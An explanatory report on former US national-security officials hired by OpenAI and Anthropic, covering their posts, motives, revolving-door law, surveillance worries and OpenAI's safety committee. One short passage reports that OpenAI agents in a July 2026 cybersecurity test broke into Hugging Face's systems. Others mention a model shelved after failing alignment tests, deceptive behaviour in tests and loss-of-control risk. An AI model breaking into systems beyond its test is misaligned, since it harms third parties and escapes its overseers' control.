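# Former national-security officials hired by frontier AI labs, 2023–2025

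## Why did AI labs recruit former national-security officials?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier AI labs, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the mid-2020s, both appointed people who had run or advised the U.S. agencies responsible for defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons. One sits on a board, two hold staff jobs, one belongs to a trust that picks directors, and eleven make up an advisory panel.

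| Person or body | Last senior government post | Lab | Type of post | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and head of US Cyber Command | OpenAI | Director | 13 June 2024 |
| Katrina Mulligan | Principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict | OpenAI | Employee | In post by June 2025 |
| Sasha Baker | Posts at the Defense Department and the National Security Council | OpenAI | Employee | In post by August 2026 |
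| Richard Fontaine | Member of the Defense Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory panel | Anthropic | Trustee | June 2025 |
| National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (eleven members) | Various, in the Senate, the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the nuclear-weapons agency, among others | Anthropic | Advisers | 27 August 2025 |

The earliest appointment with a known start date is Nakasone's, in June 2024. For Mulligan and Sasha Baker, the table gives a date by which they were in the job, according to outside accounts, but both may have started well before then.

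### What each post can do

As a director of OpenAI, Nakasone had a vote on its board. His seat also brought a place on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which in 2024 was responsible for making recommendations to the full board. By contrast, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board, it made him only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the foundation's safety committee also oversees.

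An employee has no vote and follows the company's instructions, which may mean writing policy or selling. Mulligan's job has involved a good deal of selling. Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025) describes her speaking at a defence conference as national security head of OpenAI for Government, the division that supplies OpenAI's models to public bodies. She argued for getting the technology into soldiers' hands.

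Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust select members of the company's board and advise the board and management. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that trustees have no financial stake in it.

Members of Anthropic's council only advise the company, which can ignore them. They cannot block a contract or remove an executive. Fontaine sits on both the council and the trust, so fourteen people hold the table's fifteen positions. Eleven of those positions carry no decision-making power, a distinction that is lost when admirers or critics treat the whole list as one phenomenon.

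### OpenAI drops its ban on military use

Before January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. That month, the company removed the general ban on military use but kept the ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. The new policy allowed a cyber-defence tool for the Pentagon, but apparently not a targeting system.

A few months later, Stavroula Pabst wrote in Responsible Statecraft that OpenAI had "quietly" removed the language. She noted that the company was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity and on preventing suicide among veterans. She thought OpenAI wanted military money and that the Nakasone appointment was part of the same shift.

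The timing fits that reading. The policy changed in January 2024 and Nakasone arrived in June. Later that year OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, and in June 2025 it launched OpenAI for Government. But a company planning to hold more sensitive systems would also want a better defended network, so the timing alone is not enough to establish why OpenAI wanted a general.

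### The reasons, stated and inferred

OpenAI said it appointed Nakasone partly to help protect it from theft. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it had to secure its models' weights, the supercomputers used for training and its customers' data against increasingly sophisticated attackers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. OpenAI also said Nakasone would help it understand how AI can detect and respond to cyberattacks on places like hospitals and schools. His career fits this explanation, since he had led the NSA and was the longest-serving head of Cyber Command, the military's cyber-warfare arm.

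Outsiders also saw Nakasone's appointment as a way to improve OpenAI's reputation. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) described it as an attempt to convince sceptics that the company was doing enough to keep its models safe. Pabst was harsher, saying that OpenAI created the committee Nakasone joined after senior people had left over what they saw as neglect of safety, and that the company had a reputation to repair. The two purposes are compatible, because a famous general reassures people whether or not he also improves security.

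There is much less evidence that Anthropic recruited former officials to guard against theft. Its council includes Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, but Anthropic did not present the council as a way to protect its own systems.

Anthropic did talk about geopolitics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed Fontaine to the trust by saying that democratic nations must keep the lead in responsible AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told the House committee on China in June 2025 that using AI in national-security work would show the government how adversaries might exploit similar systems. That is also an argument for the government to buy AI.

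The council's stated remit was to identify and develop "high-impact applications" in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research for the United States and its close allies, according to the announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Anthropic may have chosen two of the council's members, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, for a different reason. Both formerly ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, so they have knowledge a lab would want if it feared that a model might help somebody build a nuclear bomb.

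That remit points to a third motive, winning customers, which observers inferred and the labs came close to admitting. Anthropic said that the council would help deepen its partnerships with the public sector. According to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE, the company plans to enlarge the council as those partnerships grow, which suggests that the council isn't concerned only with risk. Both companies also had $200 million Pentagon agreements by the time the council began. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Luke James went further and argued that Anthropic was securing its place in a lucrative market, and with it priority access to scarce chips. His claim about chips is conjecture, but his claim about the market is better supported, since Anthropic was offering Claude to federal agencies for one dollar to encourage them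 to adopt it.

Former officials can help AI labs with sales. In Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*, John Mecklin, a former editor-in-chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that newcomers to defence contracting benefit from people who understand how money moves through the federal budget. He was talking about weapons start-ups and former congressional staff, but an AI company selling to the Pentagon for the first time faces the same budget process.

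The last motive is influence over policy. Anthropic gave the council a role in developing industry standards for national-security uses of AI. Anthropic also campaigns openly for strict export controls on advanced chips, a subject on which a former CIA deputy director or defence secretary can speak with more authority than an engineer. The Revolving Door Project is a watchdog group that tracks corporate hiring of public officials. In its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), Aya Dardari argued that the labs hire such people to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The newsletter also reported that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and paid outside firms $660,000, while Anthropic spent $3.53 million and paid outside firms $1.54 million.

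These sums leave little doubt that both companies want to shape policy, but they don't show that the companies used the former officials to do it. There is some evidence that such hires can backfire. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff had aggravated the people working on AI in the Trump administration. By June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government-relations job, and the council it announced that August drew on both parties. Anthropic's care over party balance probably means it was thinking about access, which, unlike expertise in network defence, depends on who holds office.

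On this evidence, security explains Nakasone's appointment better than any of the others. The staff jobs and the council look mostly like an effort to win and serve government customers. Fontaine's appointment is the hardest to explain, since a trustee with no stake in the company has little to gain from its sales.

### What the law lets a former official do

Two federal laws limit what former officials may do for a new employer. Neither prevents them from taking the job.

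The older law, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute that mainly restricts former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it. Officials who worked "personally and substantially" on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, are permanently banned from representing anyone in that matter. If the matter was only pending under their responsibility during their last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not approach their old department or agency to seek official action for another party, even on a subject they never worked on.

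Section 207 leaves a large gap because a former official can still coach the person who attends the meeting. Congress narrowed the gap for the Pentagon with section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act, in force since 12 December 2017. Inside Political Law (2018) explained that section 1045 covers behind-the-scenes "lobbying activities" as well as direct "lobbying contacts", terms it takes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act. These activities include planning and research done to support a contact. The law firm Wiley, in *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now* (2018), pointed out that section 1045 also restricts lobbying of a wider range of officials, including some outside the Defense Department. A retired general therefore cannot avoid the restrictions by lobbying the White House about a Pentagon programme.

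The lobbying ban lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and one year for one- and two-star officers, according to *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that welcomed the law. The ban also covers senior civilians of equivalent rank, and the Department of Defense (2020) issued an instruction on how to apply it.

Take a four-star general who retires on 1 February 2024 and joins the board of an AI company that June.

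| What the general may not do | Source of the ban | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the company to the government on a specific contract the general personally worked on | Section 207 | Never |
| Represent it on a specific contract that was pending under the general's responsibility in the last year of service | Section 207 | February 2026 |
| Approach the general's former department or agency for official action on the company's behalf | Section 207 | February 2025 |
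| Lobby senior executive-branch officials on Pentagon matters, or help colleagues prepare to do so | Section 1045 | February 2026 |

The general can still accept the board seat and the pay on the day the company offers them. The general can also vote on whether the company should pursue military work, advise it on defending its network, explain to colleagues how the Pentagon thinks, and give speeches. Neither ban covers Congress, so the general could even argue there for a bigger AI budget. Helping the company sell to the Pentagon is riskier. In 2024, the general could tell a sales team in broad terms how Pentagon budgeting works, but could not draft its arguments for a meeting with an assistant secretary of defense.

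Nakasone retired in February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*, and neither law barred him from joining OpenAI's board four months later.

### The revolving door

Critics of these appointments draw on an older complaint about the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates. Part of the complaint is that officials who hope for a job in industry may go easy on it while still in office, a conflict of interest that cooling-off rules don't address because they begin on the day of departure. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* linked the revolving door to agency capture, in which a public body serves the companies it should supervise, and to weaker competition and higher prices for the military.

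The best numbers are for traditional arms makers. Senator Warren's office (2023) counted 85 former government officials at Boeing, including 77 registered lobbyists, and 64 at Raytheon, including 60 lobbyists. For the AI industry, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials in early August 2026. OpenAI had 22 of them and Anthropic had 14, the two highest totals among companies.

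The figures for OpenAI and Boeing aren't directly comparable because the two counts used different criteria. Warren's office looked at defence contractors and found mostly lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project counted people from every department, including Commerce and the Treasury, in any kind of job. It counted only Biden officials, so it leaves out Republicans on Anthropic's council such as Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary in the first Trump administration. The project's tracker shows that the labs hire many former officials, but not how many of them deal with their old agencies.

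Critics also charge that these hires bring privileged access. Dardari wrote that hiring Mulligan and Sasha Baker could give OpenAI a "leg up in defense contracting". Pabst cited research from the Costs of War project which found that big technology firms won military and intelligence contracts with ceilings of at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that AI defence contractors have notably increased their spending on political influence. This evidence establishes a motive and an opportunity, but showing an actual advantage would require a contract that a lab won because of whom it had hired, and none of these critics names one.

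A third criticism is specific to AI. AI researchers mostly use "safety" to mean keeping a model from doing harm, whether through its own behaviour or through its users, while "security" means keeping out thieves and staying ahead of rival states. A board with many security people might come to see a foreign competitor as the main danger, and a delay for more testing as helping that competitor. Pabst warned that OpenAI was using safety concerns to push through an appointment that would normalise the military use of AI. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, told the public never to trust the company again, as Roytburg (2024) reported. The worry deserves attention because it could come true without anyone acting in bad faith, though it has the least data behind it of the three criticisms.

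The labs reply that they need what these officials know and that few others know it. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called Nakasone's experience "unparalleled", which is close to literally true, since no one had led Cyber Command for longer. Experience defending networks against foreign intelligence services comes largely from government work, as does knowledge of nuclear weapons design, most of which is secret.

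Congress has shown some sympathy for a related concern, that strict rules might deter good people from public service. In 2023, on Congress's orders, the Pentagon engaged the Institute for Defense Analyses to study how section 1045 and other ethics requirements affect its recruitment and retention. Another defence is that many officials did not choose to leave. The Revolving Door Project conceded that the Trump administration may have pushed out people who had planned to stay, but argued that choosing an AI company is still revealing because the private sector has plenty of jobs outside both AI and government relations.

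This argument depends largely on whether a company can hire for expertise without also gaining access to officials. In some roles it clearly can. An engineer who spent twenty years hunting intruders at the NSA brings the skill but very few contacts. A former agency head brings both, and the company gets the access even if it claims not to want it. Expertise is therefore a strong defence of hiring from the agencies but a weaker defence of hiring their former leaders, at least when the job is to win business.

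### The hiring continues in 2026

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, would fill the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. His job is to advise the company and its outside partners on using AI for national security and cyber defence, especially among America's allies, and to explain to OpenAI's staff what security agencies need in practice. He had left the Pentagon in September after months of tension with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026).

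Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, saw the hire as more of the same. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government, and that this hire posed a possible conflict of interest. Rogelberg also reports that Driscoll, while in office, had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, which gives Lee's concern some substance because the change favours companies like OpenAI. Driscoll may well have thought it the right policy, and many people outside the industry would agree with him, but with a gap of only two months, outsiders cannot tell whether that was his reason. Section 207's one-year cooling-off period still bars him from lobbying the Army for OpenAI,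 though he can advise OpenAI about the Army.

Anthropic's 2026 hiring of James Baker (no connection with Sasha Baker's post at OpenAI) fits the commercial explanation less well. Baker ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank on long-term military competition, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* reports that, as strategist-in-residence, he will lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and the competition with China. He joined while federal agencies were withdrawing Anthropic's products on President Trump's orders, a poor time to hire someone to sell to the government. His stated concerns also suggest that rivalry with China is not his overriding priority. He told Defense One that people spend too little time on the implications of a long-standing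 worry among AI safety researchers, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable faster than their makers expect.

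## What is Paul Nakasone's role at OpenAI, and what are his views?

Paul Nakasone is the only one of the fourteen former officials who sits on a lab's board of directors. He also helps decide whether OpenAI may release a new model as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which did not have that power when he joined it.

### From Cyber Command to Vanderbilt

Nakasone spent more than three decades in the Army, working largely in cyber operations and signals intelligence (intercepting communications). Around 2009 he was one of a small group of officers who planned US Cyber Command. He took over the Army's own cyber command in 2016, according to War Room's *Paul Nakasone* (2026). From 2018 until February 2024, he led both US Cyber Command and the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

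Under Nakasone, Cyber Command practised "persistent engagement", confronting foreign hackers continually, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting for them to attack. In September 2023 he announced that the NSA would open an AI Security Center. Edwards reported in *Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm* (2026) that the center's task was to develop best practices and risk frameworks so that defence contractors could adopt AI securely. Nakasone had therefore worked on protecting AI systems before OpenAI appointed him, though as head of an intelligence agency and with a focus on espionage.

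After leaving the Army, Nakasone joined Vanderbilt University. The university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists him as founding director of its Institute of National Defense, research professor of engineering and special adviser to the chancellor. He wants the institute to train "policymakers who can code, and coders who understand policy", according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

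In August 2026 Nakasone launched the Nakasone Group, which advises government leaders, corporations and prominent families on security threats. He is also a strategic adviser to Accrete, an AI company that works against hostile influence campaigns.

### A board rebuilt after a crisis

OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024. The board was still adding members after the upheaval of November 2023, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. The previous directors had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, that month, but he returned within days and most of them then left. By mid-2026, the only one of them still on the board was Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

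The company was also losing safety researchers. In May 2024 it disbanded its "superalignment" team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left with concerns of her own, which Firstpost's *OpenAI adds former NSA chief Gen. Paul Nakasone to board of directors* mentions.

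OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, and Nakasone joined it sixteen days later. He was an odd choice to address the researchers' complaint, because Leike's team had worried about whether anyone could control the models, and his expertise was in protecting them from intruders. OpenAI needed both kinds of protection, but in June it had added only security expertise to its board.

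### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

At first the committee could only advise. OpenAI put four directors on it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of security and alignment science. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to review the safety practices of a company he ran. OpenAI also said the committee would consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone.

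Zico Kolter, an AI safety specialist who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August 2024. OpenAI also put him on the committee with Nakasone, Altman and the others. When the 90-day review ended in September, Altman and Taylor left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and OpenAI began calling it an independent oversight body. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for each major model, and it could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns.

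Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee belongs to the foundation but oversees safety and security at both, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Kolter, the committee's chair, gave up any vote on the company's board and attends only as an observer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent about a year reviewing the restructuring plan. Delaware's attorney general said the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

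Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes a little further and describes the committee as having the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model. The committee is therefore strong on paper, but it has two weaknesses in practice. Much of what it knows about a model comes from the people who want to launch it, and Nakasone and D'Angelo, unlike Kolter, also vote on the board of the company that profits from the launch.

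That second weakness will matter more if OpenAI goes public, because shareholders will then be watching when a director delays a model. In July 2026, OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the choice as preparation for public investors.

By contrast, the committee's most recent known addition, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the committee in September 2026. He also advises the government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think OpenAI, or the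 industry, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he was encouraged that the committee's other members, including Nakasone, took the problem seriously.

Nakasone still appears to sit on both the committee and the company's board. Edwards placed him on the committee in late August 2026, and CyberScoop described him as a board member on 6 October. OpenAI had promised that a second foundation director would join Kolter as a non-voting observer on the company's board by late October. Christiano's appointment seems to have fulfilled that promise, so Nakasone would keep his vote.

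### What Nakasone thinks about AI and security

Nakasone mainly argues that AI currently favours people who defend computer networks, but that this won't last. At a security conference on 6 October 2026, he spoke of a "defender's window", when adversaries have yet to make full use of AI against critical infrastructure. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, also reports why he thinks this is urgent. When Nakasone took command in 2018, intruders needed hours to spread from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes. Defenders used to aim to spot an intrusion in one minute, decide what to do in ten and carry it out in sixty, but the average intruder now spreads in less than half the time allowed for that last step.

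Those figures show why defenders need to hurry, but if anything they suggest that attackers are ahead. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, speakers at a summit at Nakasone's university expected attackers to gain first, because new models make software flaws faster and easier to find. The disagreement may be partly about who counts as a defender. A large firm with early access to the best models can find and fix its flaws before criminals have comparable tools, but a hospital running old software can't, however good the models are.

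Nakasone's phrase also appeared in an industry letter. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that in August 2026 more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter about a narrow "defenders' window". Many of the signatories sell the tools that such a surge would require, and Nakasone's advisory firm offers private cyber defence. He may still be right, but he was repeating a position OpenAI had already taken, so his agreement is weaker support for it than an outside general's would be.

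His advice to defenders resembles the doctrine he followed at Cyber Command, which sent military teams into foreign networks, except that he now wants companies to keep searching their own. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* quotes him as saying, in an appearance with the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, that organisations must stop reacting to one episode at a time and keep improving their code and defences, "not once, but all the time".

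Nakasone's position on China has been fairly steady. When he announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, he warned that the United States should not take its lead in AI for granted. In February 2025 he told DistrictCon, a hacker conference in Washington, that the United States was falling behind its adversaries in cyberspace. In October 2026 he called a reported reorganisation of the NSA "probably necessary". The plan would create five new organisations, including one for AI and one for China.

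Nakasone supported the reorganisation but warned that big bureaucracies can spoil a good change by carrying it out badly. He was more worried about the workforce. By the figures he cited, the average age in the government's national-security workforce is 47, only 10% are under 30, and 13.5% could retire at once. He objected to attacks on public servants as people who couldn't get jobs elsewhere, and said the government had to show it valued their work. So he wants to address the government's shortage of technical skill with a stronger civil service as well as help from companies like OpenAI.

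In all these remarks, Nakasone is concerned with spies, criminals and rival states who use or steal AI, whereas Christiano is concerned with AI systems that escape their makers' control. Nakasone did say in June 2024 that he wanted to help make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, "safe and beneficial to people around the world". This closely paraphrases OpenAI's mission statement and gives little idea of what he would do if a model passed every security check but still behaved deceptively in tests.

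### Snowden's objection and the surveillance record

The day after OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment, Edward Snowden wrote that there was "only one reason" to put a former NSA director on a board, and called the choice a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth", as Roytburg reported. Snowden had criticised OpenAI in 2023 for keeping its training data and model weights from the public. Now he evidently feared that the NSA would gain access to what people type into ChatGPT, which can be more intimate than anything in their email.

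That fear has some basis in the NSA's history. Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining the contents of foreigners' messages from large internet companies. Both programmes began long before Nakasone took charge in 2018, and Congress had ended the bulk collection of phone records by then.

Nakasone defended the other programme, which rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The law lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year, but no judge signs a warrant for each target. When an American writes to a target, the government collects that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for Americans' names. In January 2023 Nakasone argued for renewing the law before the Privacy and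 Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calling the intelligence irreplaceable. Later that year the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had misused the collection more than 278,000 times. Congress renewed the law in April 2024, two months after Nakasone retired and two months before he joined OpenAI.

Nakasone's December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden is less famous but may be more relevant. In it, he confirmed that the NSA was buying records of internet traffic from commercial sellers, including some about purely domestic traffic. The agency didn't need a warrant because it was buying the records. They showed which computers had connected to each other, but not what people had written. Still, Nakasone had run an agency that saw commercial data as a legitimate way around a slow legal process, and he was now joining a company that held an enormous amount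 of it.

Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the choice of Nakasone, citing the respect he had among security professionals. Defenders can also make a legal argument. If Section 702 covers OpenAI, the government can compel it to hand over foreigners' chats whoever sits on its board, so it would have little need for a friendly director.

This reply is good but incomplete, since companies have choices even under a legal order. Yahoo fought an earlier version of these demands in a secret court in 2007 and 2008, though it lost. A company also decides how long to keep its users' chats and whether to offer the government anything the law doesn't require. A director who trusts the NSA could influence those decisions in the agency's favor without breaking any rule, and he might believe he was protecting the country.

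Snowden gave no example of OpenAI passing on user data because of Nakasone, and there is none in Roytburg's account. Snowden's post was a prediction based on Nakasone's career. Outsiders would struggle to check it, because secrecy rules prevent companies from describing most national-security orders and allow them to publish the totals only in broad ranges. The accusation is unproven, though a whistleblower, a leaked order or a court case could settle the matter. Users who distrust the NSA have reason to be careful about what they type into any American chatbot, whether or not the company has a general on its board.

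OpenAI has grown closer to the NSA for reasons that don't depend on Nakasone. By August 2026 the agency had a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing AI models, and a senior official wanted access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The official did not name the companies taking part. Testing a model doesn't require reading its users' conversations, so this is not what Snowden predicted. But if OpenAI takes part, Nakasone's old agency would examine models whose release his committee must approve, and he could have to weigh the judgement of former colleagues.

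### The committee and the troubles of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of event a safety and security committee exists for, and Nakasone was well placed to judge it because he had spent years studying how intruders behave inside networks. The committee did not comment publicly. By 11 September Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's incidents, Сизов reported, and OpenAI had not answered a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of the company's approach to safety.

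In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, this is a problem for the committee, because its directors meet only occasionally and need employees to tell them what the official briefings leave out.

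Between those two episodes, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October 2026, according to a late-September Reuters report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The committee had the power to force such a decision. It may have done so, or it may have approved a choice executives had already made. Jain's explanation is consistent with both possibilities.

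No public record shows what Nakasone himself did about the break-in, the dismissals or the shelved model.

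## What do Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker do at OpenAI?

Katrina Mulligan sells OpenAI's models to American security agencies and negotiates the terms, while Sasha Baker runs the company's policy on national security. Mulligan helped negotiate OpenAI's most disputed military deal, the February 2026 agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Both women spoke at the staff meeting hours before Sam Altman announced the agreement.

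### Two government careers

Mulligan began as Barack Obama's paralegal and was the first person he hired for his Senate campaign, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. After law school she spent more than 15 years at the Justice Department, in the intelligence community, on the National Security Council staff and at the Pentagon. In 2013 she led the Obama administration's media and public policy response to Edward Snowden's leaks, according to her LinkedIn page, cited in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. At the Pentagon she was second in command of the office for special operations and then, in her last government job, chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth.

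Baker joined the civil service as a trainee at the White House budget office and rose to deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary Ashton Carter. She then advised Senator Elizabeth Warren and was deputy policy director of Warren's 2020 presidential campaign. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also lists a senior planning post at the National Security Council. The Senate confirmed her as the Pentagon's deputy policy chief in February 2022. She ran the policy office as acting under secretary from mid-2023 until she left at the end of April 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Sasha Baker, acting undersecretary for policy, to exit DoD in April* (2024).

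Mulligan joined OpenAI first. In July 2025 she said she had started about a year and a half earlier, so around January 2024, the month OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use. She thought at most one colleague already there had a national-security background. Baker's start date is less clear. She held a visiting fellowship in the 2024–25 academic year, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*, and was at OpenAI by 27 February 2026.

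### Selling to agencies and shaping rules

By February 2026, Baker headed national security policy at OpenAI and Mulligan led national security for OpenAI for Government, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Mulligan had previously done both jobs. In June 2025, FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government* described her as head of national security policy and partnerships.

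A head of partnerships finds agencies that might use the models, shows them what the models can do and negotiates contracts. A head of policy works out which uses the company should support and which laws it should ask for, and sometimes advises against a sale. Because OpenAI splits the jobs, its head of policy can object to a deal without missing a sales target.

Their roles overlap. In UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), Mulligan said that on any given day she might be designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Pentagon or negotiating terms. She therefore helps set the limits on deals she is also trying to close. Baker takes OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technology, which presumably helps sales. The cooling-off rules probably barred her from lobbying on Pentagon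 matters until April 2026, which would have been one reason to leave that winter's negotiations to Mulligan.

### From the nuclear laboratories to the Pentagon

Mulligan told a conference run by The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that OpenAI deliberately began its national-security work with the national laboratories. ClearanceJobs quotes her as saying that the labs "were ready, and they understood what was coming". Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, now use OpenAI's models for research. OpenAI put its model weights on a classified government supercomputer, the first time it had put them outside its own infrastructure.

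The United States doesn't test nuclear weapons, so the National Nuclear Security Administration has to certify the ageing stockpile every year without tests, which keeps getting harder. Mulligan hopes that using OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer will improve the mathematics and science enough for the country to keep its no-testing policy for longer. OpenAI is very worried about theft, so letting a copy of its weights leave its own systems was a large step, although a classified supercomputer may be as safe a place for it as any.

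By June 2025 Mulligan was working on four projects, with the national labs, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Two weeks later OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a division that combined its existing work with the national labs, the Air Force's research laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. OpenAI (2025) said the division would offer secure versions of its best models, hands-on help, advance notice of what was coming and, in limited cases, custom models for national security.

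The division's first new deal was a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, on which the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million. The uses OpenAI listed were mostly administrative: better health care for service members and their families, easier analysis of programme and purchasing data, and cyber defence. All uses had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

That list was only a starting point, because the Pentagon hadn't settled what it wanted. Mulligan praised this in *Cracking the Code* (2025), a session at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual gathering of officials and executives. She said the government normally works out its requirements in secret and then asks industry to meet them, but this time it admitted it didn't know and asked the labs for help. "We have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do," she said. She is probably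 right about the technology. But the arrangement also lets suppliers help define the demand they will later be paid to meet, and OpenAI is unusually well placed to do that because its negotiator used to run the Army secretary's office.

### Mulligan's case for faster adoption

Mulligan thinks the American government's main problem with AI is using too little of it. She told the Aspen audience that when people ask her about the biggest risk, she always says it is carrying on as before. She cited an Edelman survey which found that 30-odd per cent of people in the United States and Britain trust AI, against more than 70 per cent in China. Democracies could therefore build the best AI and still lose because people were too scared to use it.

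The survey only weakly supports this, because it measures how people feel about AI, not whether their caution is justified. The general public also doesn't choose an army's software. On the same panel, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, said that military use grows quickly once a senior commander starts using the technology and orders everyone else to use it. If he is right, a few hundred officers, rather than public opinion, limit military adoption of AI.

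She was more cautious about combat, saying the models needed further testing before anyone relied on them in war. She would rather start with military health care, including research on traumatic brain injury. She said OpenAI was not "right now" in the business of enabling mass surveillance or taking people out of critical decisions, but she didn't know what the future would hold and thought the company would have to stress-test its policy limits as models improved. Seven months later, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

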